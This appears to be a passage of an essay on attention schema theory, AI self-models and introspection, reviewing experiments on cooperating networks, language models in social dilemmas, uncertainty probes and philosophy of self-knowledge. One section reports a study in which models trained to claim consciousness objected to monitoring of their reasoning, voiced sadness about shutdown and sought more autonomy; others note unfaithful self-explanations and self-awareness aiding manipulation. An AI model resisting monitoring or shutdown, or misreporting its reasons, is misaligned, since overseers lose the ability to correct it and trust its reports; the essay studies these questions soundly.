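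The theory tries to explain why people claim to be aware, and Graziano says explicitly that it does not explain how anyone has a subjective experience. It also suggests that a machine would need an attention mechanism and a descriptive model of that mechanism to make the same claim. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that today's language models arguably already have the mechanism, so the missing part would be the model of it.

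Graziano gives the attention schema two uses. The first is to control attention, since engineers generally control a device better when the controller contains a model of it. He admits that he doesn't know whether this would help computers. His main argument is for the second, social use, which is predicting what other people will do. Frank will sit in a chair only if he is aware of it, so to predict what Frank will do, you have to judge what he is aware of. Graziano proposes that people make this judgement with the same machinery that models their own attention. Brain imaging gives him some support, because a region called the temporoparietal junction seems to be involved both in people's own visual awareness and in attributing awareness to others, though he adds that the region is still poorly understood.

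From this he concludes that a machine must be able to attribute awareness to itself and to other people to be socially competent. Without that ability, he writes, "our computers are sociopaths". In a later essay quoted by Futurism, he says that without consciousness people would "lack the tools for prosocial behavior". In a recorded interview, PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, he argues that current language models have some of the pieces but lack a stable, automatic self-model, and that building one in could make AI cooperative instead of merely compliant.

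His comparison with human sociopaths shows a gap in his argument. He says they are conscious and attribute awareness to themselves, but are impaired at perceiving it in others. So even on his account a self-model is not enough, because the machine must also apply it to other people. Applying it may not be enough either, since a good swindler uses his skill at judging what a victim has noticed to cheat.

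### Networks that predict their own attention

In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) trained small teams of agents by trial and error on two games. In one, the agents had to avoid randomly moving ghosts, and in the other, two agents had to clean a maze as quickly as possible. They compared five ways of connecting an agent's attention to a second module with a memory. In the version closest to Graziano's theory, the module learned to predict the agent's attention and could also switch parts of it off.

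Teams with this version scored highest in both games, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantages marginal. When they rearranged the parts, a variant that predicted its own attention but could not control it was not among the two best, so self-prediction alone may not explain the benefit. They did not test whether the module could represent other agents' attention, leaving that to future work.

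Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) adapted the same design to ask that question in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their networks sorted pictures into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. A plain network divides a picture into 256 patches, calculates attention scores for how strongly each patch should influence the others, and uses these scores to classify the picture. A network with an attention schema first passes the scores to a module with two outputs. One is a mask that sets some of the scores to zero, and the remaining scores are the network's final attention. The other is a prediction of that final attention. Training gave classification a weight of 95% and attention prediction 5%.

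The researchers then recorded the attention scores of one network, the sender, while it classified pictures, and made a scrambled copy of each record. Another network, the receiver, had to tell the real records from the scrambled ones. The receiver had also learned to classify pictures. The researchers froze all but its final layers and trained those on 1,314 labelled records. The table shows the receivers' average accuracy over 27 tests in each case, where guessing would score 50%.

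| | Sender with a schema | Sender without one |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver with a schema | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| Receiver without one | 70.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the sender a schema raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average, while giving the receiver one raised it by 6. The receiver's schema added 10 points when the sender also had one, but only 2 when it didn't, which could easily be chance. This is some evidence against the idea that modelling oneself brings a general ability to model others, because the schema clearly helped receivers only with senders built like themselves. Receivers with no self-model could still read schema senders fairly well after training on labelled examples, much as a probe learns to read a language model's activations.

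The task is also easier than predicting what the sender will attend to next, because the receiver only has to detect the scrambling.

Networks with a schema have extra components, which might make them better learners in general. To check this, Farrell and colleagues retrained both kinds of network on a second picture task instead of the attention records. The schema made no significant difference on either picture task. They estimated that the retraining comparison had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they observed, so they could have missed a slight benefit, but a slight benefit would not explain a 22-point gap.

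### Colouring a picture together

In the last experiment, two networks coloured the same picture over many turns. On each turn, both chose which pixels to colour, knowing what the other had coloured before but not what it was choosing now. Both received the same reward,

R = 0.5d/(1 + 1.7v)

where d is the number of newly coloured pixels and v is the number that both networks chose on that turn. If they colour 100 new pixels without overlapping, the reward is 50. If 10 pixels overlap, it falls to 50/18, or about 2.8. To do well, each network therefore has to anticipate where the other will colour.

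| Team | Mean reward | Mean overlap (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks with a schema | 2.04 | 54.5 |
| One with, one without | 1.91 | 54.9 |
| Neither with a schema | 1.76 | 57.8 |

Teams with two schemas earned 16% more than teams with none. These figures are averages over all of training, so they reflect how quickly the teams learned as well as how well they eventually played. Adding one schema to a team produced almost 90% of the reduction in overlap, which fits the idea that a team benefits mainly from having a predictable member.

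Unexpectedly, the network with the schema in the mixed teams coloured few pixels, while its plain partner coloured more and more as training went on. Farrell and colleagues infer that the plain network had learned to predict its partner, while the schema network had trouble predicting the plain one. If so, the self-model helped the plain network more than the network that had it. A simpler possible explanation is that the schema network coloured so little that its partner had little to collide with, and could colour freely without predicting anything.

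### Where the predictability comes from

An earlier experiment suggests how learning to predict itself could make a network easier for others to predict. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, sort small photographs and tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Some of the networks also had to predict their own activations. Training minimised

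L = w₁ × (classification error) + w₂ × |â − a|²/n

where a is the list of n activations, â is the network's prediction of them, and w₁ and w₂ set how much each part counts.

Self-prediction made the networks simpler on both measures used, the spread of connection strengths in the final layer and an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively uses. Accuracy usually changed little, although a heavy emphasis on self-prediction ruined it in the smallest networks. Premakumar and colleagues propose that simpler networks should be easier for others to predict, and so make better partners, but they did not test this with a second network. They also cite Liu and colleagues when they write that an attention schema "greatly improves performance" in cooperative settings, though Liu and colleagues had described only marginal advantages.

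A network can reduce its self-prediction error either by making better predictions or by making its activations easier to predict. A commenter on the researchers' post, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, described an extreme case in which the network always predicts that its activations are zero and learns to keep them close to zero. It would predict itself well without having a meaningful self-model.

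Less extreme cases work in a similar way. Suppose each guess is off by 10% of the true value. If the network halves all its activations, the errors halve too and the squared error falls to a quarter of its original value, even though the guesses are still off by 10%.

The commenter suggested comparing these networks with ones trained with a simple penalty on large activations, |a|², instead of self-prediction. The researchers replied that the two penalties are not equivalent, because self-prediction also depends on how the activations vary together. But they agreed the comparison was a good idea and said they would add it to their plans.

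The mask may also explain part of Farrell's result. The records from schema networks contained the attention scores after the mask had set some to zero, while the plain networks had no mask. Scrambling a record scatters its zeros, and a receiver might easily spot this whether or not the sender had learned to predict its own attention.

### The missing comparisons

Researchers could test whether the self-model matters by building a network that lacks one but is as easy for other networks to predict as a schema network. They could keep the mask but drop the training to predict attention, or penalise large activations, and adjust the network until its predictability matches. If pairs of these networks also earned about 2.04 in the colouring task, the self-model would be just one way to become predictable. If they earned clearly less, the self-model would be contributing something beyond predictability.

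The closest existing work, *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), rewarded agents directly for being predictable. Each agent learned to predict what it would see next from what it could see now and the action it took. It earned a bonus for acting as nearby teammates would expect. It had no access to their predictions, so it estimated them by applying its own prediction model to the part of the scene that they could also see. The agents did not model their own attention or internal states.

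In one task, three agents had to occupy three locations. Without the bonus, they tended to head for the same location, and with it they learned to spread out. The average score barely changed, from 139 to 141, but in a similar task with agents of different sizes and speeds it rose from 284 to 312. A variant that rewarded agents for matching only their own expectations scored 156 on the first task and 292 on the second. This variant involves a kind of self-prediction, but the agent predicts what it will see, not what is happening inside it. With only five training runs of each version, none of these gains is conclusive.

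The other missing comparison is a plain network whose partner gets forecasts from a separate program trained on the network's past moves. If these forecasts raised the team's reward as much as a schema does, the network would not need to model itself for its partner's sake.

*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that observing others can be enough for coordination. Its agents inferred others' beliefs solely from their behaviour, and they collided less and duplicated less work than agents without this ability. But they also kept a representation of their own beliefs and goals, so the study doesn't show that agents can coordinate without a self-model.

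Even if both comparisons favoured the alternatives, a self-model might be convenient, because a network can learn to predict itself without a partner present, while an outside predictor needs a record of the network's past moves.

### Skill and willingness

Both networks in the colouring task received the same reward, so neither could gain at the other's expense. The agents in the maze also earned a collective reward. These experiments therefore measured skill at coordinating, not willingness to cooperate when an agent would do better for itself by letting its partner down. Graziano's warning about sociopathic machines is mostly about that willingness.

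The same skill can help agents cooperate or compete. Farrell and colleagues say that being easy to understand is probably a disadvantage in competition. Ma and colleagues used a prediction model to help teammates anticipate each other, then used the same kind of model to train agents to surprise their opponents. In a game where agents had to reach a goal and keep opponents away from it, this raised the average score from 4.6 to 19.5. Premakumar's team also warn, in their post *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, that greater self-awareness might make a system better at manipulating its users.

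Testing willingness to cooperate would require giving the networks separate rewards. In the colouring task, for example, each network could earn points only for its own pixels but be able to paint over its partner's. If networks with a schema then painted over fewer of their partners' pixels than equally skilled networks without one, that would support Graziano's claim.

### Telling models that they face themselves

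Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, did give language models separate rewards, but they varied only what they told the models and did not add a self-model. In each round of a 20-round public goods game, two models received 10 points apiece and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each model. If both contributed everything, each finished the round with 16 points, compared with 10 if neither contributed. If one contributed everything and the other nothing, the contributor finished with 8 and the other with 18.

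GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3 235B. In some games, the researchers told each model that it was playing another AI agent. In others they told it, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told some models to prioritise collective welfare and others to maximise their own payoff.

The table shows how much the average contribution per round changed when a model was told it was playing itself. It covers games in which both players had the same instruction. For the second version, the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasoning before each move.

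| Model | Collective, first version | Selfish, first version | Collective, second version | Selfish, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first version, believing that they were playing themselves made models with the collective instruction less generous and models with the selfish instruction more generous. In the second version, the changes were much smaller, and three of them went the other way. The direction could also depend on the number of players. When four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played together under the collective instruction, telling them so raised their contributions by up to about 2.5 points, although models with that instruction had contributed less in the two-player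 games when they believed they were playing themselves.

Long and Teplica are unsure why this happens, because the models seldom mentioned that they were playing themselves. Some did note that their opponent could reason as they could. A selfish model might therefore expect its generosity to be returned, while a model told to serve the group might start to treat exploitation as a risk. Either way, telling a model that it is playing itself has no fixed effect on how cooperative it is.

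*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found a more regular pattern in newer models. The researchers used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further.

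Self-interest can explain why similarity encourages cooperation. Suppose a player gets 3 points if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating alone. A model assumes that the other player will match its choice with probability b and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns the model an average of 3b points and defecting earns it 2, so cooperating is better when b is above two-thirds. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. The models nevertheless often reasoned this way, and in writing out their reasoning they regularly cited their own payoff and rarely the welfare of both players.

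Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores supplied from outside, even when the scores were random noise. Models cooperated more consistently when they judged the similarity themselves after reading the other player's answers and reasoning. But they systematically rated other models as highly similar to themselves, so this consistency may come more from generous ratings than from accurate self-knowledge.

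A model that has been told a name or a score is still far from having an attention schema. Chua and colleagues came a little closer by training models to claim that they were conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that the models began to object to having their reasoning monitored, expressed sadness about being shut down, and wanted more autonomy, though none of this appeared in the training text. They remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models. The team's own account, *Consciousness Cluster*, reports a similar pattern of preferences in Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 without any such training.

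Graziano would not accept this as a test of his theory, because he distinguishes a machine that only says it is aware from one whose words draw on a model of attention. Still, these models reported no new concern for others once they claimed to be conscious. If a model acted on its dislike of monitoring, a group that relies on probes to judge its members' reliability would find it harder to work with.

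## What could self-knowledge add that an outside number cannot?

A confidence number helps a group decide whose answer to follow. But people who work together also explain their doubts, warn each other about their own bad habits and make promises. If self-knowledge helps a group in a way that no outside estimate can, it is probably in doing these things.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker gave cooperation a central role in his 1988 essay "On Knowing One's Own Mind", quoted in Winokur's *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* (2022). Partners tell each other what they believe, want and intend so that they can predict each other's actions and correct beliefs they know to be false. Shoemaker argues that these reports are useful only if speakers know their own minds directly. If speakers had to work out their beliefs by watching their own behaviour, their partners could usually save time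 by watching it themselves.

This argument depends on the effort involved, which is different for AI. Running a probe adds almost no computation to producing an answer, so whoever runs a model doesn't have to wait for it to report its confidence. The argument is stronger for a partner who sees only the model's text.

### A man who cannot look inward

Shoemaker also argued that a rational being could not lack self-knowledge. He was attacking the idea that we perceive our own minds through an inner sense. If we did, someone could lack that sense as a blind person lacks sight. This "self-blind" person would be intelligent and rational and would understand what a belief is, but could learn about his own beliefs only the way other people learn about them.

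MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a set of seminar notes, calls the supposedly self-blind person George. Suppose George sees that it is raining. He understands that "It's raining, but I don't believe it" defeats itself, because the first half expresses a belief that the second half denies. To avoid such sentences, he learns to say "I believe it's raining" whenever he is ready to say that it's raining. Nothing he says or does shows that he lacks self-knowledge, so Shoemaker concludes that calling him self-blind is absurd.

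Amy Kind objects, in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003), that Shoemaker confuses introspective awareness with self-knowledge, since George might have self-knowledge without getting it by introspection. The MIT notes raise a similar worry, that George seems as aware of his own mind as anyone else but has no special way of knowing it. Fricke (2018), in *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*, repeats Alex Byrne's question about a version of Shoemaker's argument, which is whether Shoemaker has only described a strategy for faking self-knowledge.

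George's partners can predict and correct him as well as they could anyone else, whether or not he is faking. So if Shoemaker is right that George's behaviour would be normal, a group can get the benefits of self-knowledge from a member with no inner sense.

### Saying why one is unsure

Suppose a member gives its answer a 60% chance of being right. The group's next step should depend on why the member is unsure. If the question is ambiguous, someone should ask what it means. If a document is missing, someone should find it, and if two sources conflict, someone should check them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a finding by Warren and colleagues that, in fact-checking, explanations of a model's uncertainty seemed more helpful than a verdict and a number alone.

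An outside monitor can provide part of such an explanation. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) sorted words of doubt into ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each group, they calculated the direction in a model's hidden state that leads it towards those words and away from words of certainty. They could then measure how far the model's state pointed in each direction at every token. They asked Qwen3.5 27B whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. The reading was "incompleteness" while the model wrote that Shakespeare never specifies which hand, and "conflicting evidence" when it wrote about Hamlet's love and cruelty.

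This method needs no labelled answers or extra samples, but it needs access to the hidden states. It identifies only the kind of doubt, whereas a member that says "I don't know whether you mean the city or the state" tells the group exactly what to ask. Another model could often find that ambiguity by reading the question, though it might not know which meaning the member had chosen.

### A task with no track record

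People who face an unfamiliar task can say that they have never done anything like it. Trained probes and corrections often do badly on new kinds of questions, so self-knowledge seems likely to be useful there.

A model's stated confidence can also be miscalibrated on a new task. Afrin and Shihab proved that no correction to a confidence score, including one the model states itself, can be guaranteed to work on a new task without labelled answers from that task. The model's estimate of how well it is doing is based on earlier tasks, where the same level of confidence may have corresponded to a different success rate.

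Braun and colleagues compared methods that need no labelled answers, using Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small on questions from four benchmarks. They multiplied their measure of doubt by the average entropy of the model's word choices while it reasoned, and the resulting score separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.711. Asking the models to assess their own answers gave 0.567. Even the length of a model's output gave 0.686, because wrong answers tended to be longer, though this signal almost disappeared among answers of similar length.

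These questions were of familiar kinds, so they don't show how well the methods would work on a new kind of task. For such a task, a group could also ask for several answers and see whether they agree, or have someone check a small sample. Checking a maths problem takes little effort, but for a year-long construction project the group may have only the member's opinion and whatever a monitor can read.

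### Adjusting one's scale

Partners can also adjust what they mean by "fairly sure" as they talk. If you keep telling me that I sound too certain, I can express less confidence without either of us having to wait for a long record of my answers.

A program can translate one member's scale into another's, but it needs past results to learn from. One could also give the model the program's estimate to use in conversation. In *Resisting Correction*, Cataneo (2026) tried something like this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on 500 school maths problems. After the model answered, it received an outside confidence figure, such as 25%. When ordered to report that figure, it reported 25%. When simply asked how confident it was, it answered 65% on average, and its replies were almost unrelated to the figures it had received.

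This is a single small model, and larger ones may respond better. The group could also avoid the problem by showing the outside figure next to the answer. In either case, adjusting a scale depends more on responding to feedback than on introspection. I can learn to say "fairly sure" less often without learning anything new about how my mind works.

### Teaching others about one's errors

A colleague might warn you that she confuses two similar drug names and ask you to check them. Her warning is more useful than a probability of error because you learn what to look for and how to prevent the mistake.

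Outsiders can find out by experiment which features of a prompt affect a model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one model, the investigator, looks for odd behaviour in another, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and counts how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the range of numbers the function would return in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The original names had evidently caused the mistake, and anyone who works with Gemma can now avoid such names.

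An investigation costs roughly one to two dollars with a leading model, and under a tenth of that with a cheaper one. These prices are reasonable for investigating a recurring mistake, but expensive if a group needs an explanation of every answer.

Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 another model's transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change that model's behaviour. Three tools for interpreting the model's internal activations did not improve Claude's predictions. The tools' output usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. A probe that helps a group decide when to doubt an answer may therefore not help explain it.

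Could the model explain itself more cheaply? Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found some evidence that it could. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Other models then predicted what it would answer about a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and B the share with it, the normalised gain is

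(B − A)/(1 − A)

which is the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. The models' own explanations gave gains of 11% to 37%. The models came from five families, such as GPT-5 and Gemma 3. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, the gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family.

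This difference is small. Suppose a partner correctly predicts 70% of a model's answers without any explanation. With the average gain from the GPT-5 models' own explanations, 35.9%, it would predict 80.8%. With the gain from other models' explanations, 31.7%, it would predict 79.5%. Those other models were explaining their own answers, not the first model's. An outsider trying to explain the first model, and able to experiment on it as Karvonen's investigator did, might close the gap.

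Other attempts to find an advantage for self-explanation have had mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change each model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models learned to explain themselves better than other models could, including more capable ones. But the training changes the model that does the explaining, so strictly speaking, a modified copy is explaining the original, and an outsider with a copy could presumably do the same.

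The warning about drug names doesn't have to come from introspection either. My colleague may know about her mistakes only because a pharmacist keeps pointing them out. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises this possibility for models that were trained to have randomly chosen preferences and could then report them accurately. The models may have learned a fact about themselves in training and recalled it, without monitoring how they made each choice. A partner who wants to avoid the error only needs the explanation to be true.

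### Answering for what one says

Suppose an AI system deletes a shared file and a colleague asks why. The colleague wants the reason the system acted on, so that everyone can decide whether to trust it with files again.

Winokur describes several views of what exchanging reasons requires. Charles Siewert accepts that animals might cooperate well by showing what they want and believe, without representing their own minds. But he argues that they could not justify their actions to each other, because a justification has to cite the agent's actual beliefs and desires. Robert Brandom sees nothing incoherent in a community whose members ask for and give reasons without having the word "I". Steven Levine replies that this works for claims about the world, such as "the climate is changing", but not when someone challenges what you did or what you say you saw.

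Levine seems right about the deleted file. "It was a duplicate" is a fact about the file, but it explains the deletion only if the system deleted the file for that reason. Somebody therefore has to know something about the system, but it doesn't follow that the system must know it by introspection. John Greco thinks people can give their reasons despite the ordinary fallibility of human thinking, without specially secure access to their own minds. An investigator might also find the reason by rerunning the system with the duplicate removed.

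The system's own account can be badly wrong. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and explained that, when the numbers were equal, its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model that gave them, all five predicting models were wrong about what that model would do next.

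GPT-5.2 also failed to behave consistently with a principle it had stated. This illustrates the difference between describing oneself and making a commitment. If I predict that I will finish a report by Friday and then don't, I was wrong, but if I promised to finish it, I also let you down. An outside estimate that I have a 95% chance of finishing helps you plan, but it doesn't commit anyone to finishing the report.

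A promise requires control over one's later behaviour more than insight into one's present state, because the speaker can make the promise come true. For an AI system, other software could provide some of that control, for example by blocking any action that would break the commitment. The promise should also be realistic, and an outside estimate of the system's abilities could help with that. If the promise is broken, a group may hold the company that runs the system responsible, whether or not the system can introspect.

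### Reviewing one's own reasons

The philosopher Tyler Burge makes a stronger claim for self-knowledge, based on what he calls critical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes this as reasoning in which you are aware of your reasons as reasons. To judge whether a thought supports your conclusion well, you have to know which thought it is. A creature without self-knowledge might change its mind, but it couldn't critically review its own thinking.

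Shoemaker argued similarly that noticing a contradiction among your beliefs will make you resolve it only if you also know that the contradictory claims are ones you believe. Fricke disagrees. Suppose there are good reasons to think the key is in the drawer, but I open the drawer and it isn't there. I can see the conflict and look for what went wrong without thinking about what I believe.

Shoemaker concedes that some belief revision is automatic, but insists that a deliberate investigation, such as running an experiment to settle a question, requires knowledge of one's own beliefs. Fricke agrees that scientists rely on explicit knowledge of their aims and theories, but points out that they keep this knowledge in notes and publications, where anyone can read it. AI agents could do the same by writing their claims and reasons in a shared document, which another model could review for errors.

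A written record gives a group most of what it needs from critical reasoning if the record lists the reasons that actually led to the conclusion. Someone also has to act on the review, because a member may keep a plan even after others find a flaw in it. The group can then refuse to follow the plan.

Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection is as valuable as Burge's argument suggests. In *Don't Think Twice* (2019), he argues that common sense grossly misrepresents the value of reflection. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* quotes him as calling reflection "a mixed bag", since it sometimes improves our beliefs, sometimes makes them worse, and sometimes changes nothing. He compares some of the mechanisms behind it to yes-men because they make us more confident in what we already believe without making us more reliable.

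A group would be better off without self-checking that only confirms a member's first answer. If a member rechecks its answer and raises its confidence from 60% to 90% without becoming more accurate, a log-odds vote will give that answer over five times as much weight as it should. Language models seem prone to this, since they tend to accept their own mistakes more readily than those of other models. Kornblith's point doesn't refute Burge, who describes what critical reasoning involves, not how often it succeeds. But it means a group has to test whether a member's reflection helps before giving it any weight.

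### "It is probably a golf ball"

So far the choice has been between a member's judgement about itself and someone else's judgement about it. A member can also express uncertainty without judging its own mind.

Gareth Evans observed in 1982, in a remark Fricke quotes, that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same outward facts as you would if asked "Will there be a third world war?" You don't search your mind for a belief. Byrne turns this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. The rule is safe because even if you are wrong about p, you do believe it, so what you say about yourself is true.

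Evans and Byrne want to explain how people get self-knowledge, but a group can use a member's judgment about the world without the member turning it into a statement about itself. Suppose a member sees a small white object at the far end of a field. It can say "I'm fairly sure that it's a golf ball", which is about the member, or "It is probably a golf ball", which is about the object. If the member puts the chance that it's a golf ball at 80%, the group can use that number in the log-odds rule like any other.

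Such a statement may even do better than the confidence that Bahrami's pairs shared. In his model, a poor observer's report counted for as much as a good observer's, because each reported the strength of their impression divided by its noise, x/σ. Suppose instead that each observer reports a correct probability. If the true contrast difference is equally likely to be +μ or −μ, and the noise is bell-shaped, the log-odds are

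2μx/σ²

Each observer's log-odds are x/σ multiplied by 2μ/σ, so a noisier observer gets less weight. Adding the two gives the best possible joint decision, and the listener doesn't need to know how sensitive either observer is.

The observer still has to allow for the noise. It might do this by representing how reliable its own vision is, which would be implicit metacognition. But it might instead have learned from experience that something that looks like this from this far away is a golf ball four times out of five. The observer doesn't have to think or say anything about its own mind in either case.

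Many tests of "self-reported" confidence in language models may be collecting statements of this kind. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model a question and its own earlier answer, and asked it to classify "how likely the answer above is to be correct" on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model could respond by thinking only about the question, and a different model could respond to the same prompt.

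Statements about the world can also convey the reasons for a doubt. A group that hears "the photograph is blurred" knows to get a better photograph. Reasons can also keep people from counting the same evidence twice, which probabilities alone cannot do. If an AI system says that a scan probably shows disease because of a shadow in the upper left, a doctor who has already allowed for that shadow knows not to count it again.

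This works only if the shadow led the system to its conclusion, and that is a fact about the system. The shadow may be real even if the system was responding to something else, such as the hospital's name on the scan. A group also can't use statements about the world alone to decide which member should take a task that nobody has started, because that depends on the members. So a group needs some knowledge of its members, but good probabilities about the world are enough for deciding whose answer to follow.

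### When the probe's reading goes back to the model

Suppose engineers connect a probe to a model and add the probe's reading to the model's input as text. When the probe estimates a 40% chance that the model's answer is right, the model uses that figure to report its uncertainty to its partner and request help. Together, the model and the probe monitor and control their own behaviour, so perhaps the whole system has self-knowledge.

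*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) divides the work the other way round. The model estimates whether it is likely to solve a problem and whether it has solved it, and an outside program uses those estimates to decide when to try again or stop. This also forms a loop, which requires both the model and the program.

Whether such a system introspects depends on the definition. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* doesn't require immediate or privileged access, so a model that reports its probe's reading could qualify. Under the definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, the model introspects only if a third party couldn't learn the same thing as reliably with no more computation. The company that runs the model could, because it can read the same probe, but a competitor who sees only the model's text could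 not. Whether the model introspects therefore depends on who counts as a third party, which seems odd.

The probe interprets the model from outside, but that may not set it apart from human self-knowledge. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that we learn about our own beliefs and decisions by applying to ourselves the ability we use to read other people's minds. *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (2014) describes a later version of his theory, in which this process is fast and unconscious and uses the same sensory channels as our interpretation of others. On this theory, we are interpreting ourselves even when we feel that we are looking directly at our thoughts.

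If he is right, a person is also a system in which one part interprets signs of what the other parts are doing, so being an interpreter doesn't disqualify the probe. Being trained by outsiders doesn't disqualify it either, if Heyes and colleagues are right that children learn explicit metacognition from the people around them.

Winokur defends the value of a more direct kind of access. Suppose Maya says that she loves comic books, and Roman replies that she has only tricked herself into thinking so. Maya will normally respond by explaining what is good about comic books rather than by giving evidence about her own psychology. On one account of direct access, her view of those reasons settles her attitude, so she can know the attitude without collecting evidence about herself. A probe's reading is evidence about the model, and it can conflict with what the model concludes from its reasons.

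Winokur also warns that if Maya knew her beliefs only by interpreting evidence, Roman could dispute that evidence, and they might never reach the subject they disagreed about. Worse, he could persuade her that she already agreed with him, which would make her what Winokur calls an "epistemic hostage." The argument shows only that direct access to one's beliefs would be useful, and Winokur says readers can accept it without deciding whether people have such access.

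The warning applies well to a model that reads its confidence from text in its prompt. Anyone who can write into the prompt can give the model a false reading, and it may have no other way to check. Engineers could send the reading through a protected channel, or let it trigger a request for help without involving the model. With the second method, the group gets the request when it needs one, but the model learns nothing about itself.
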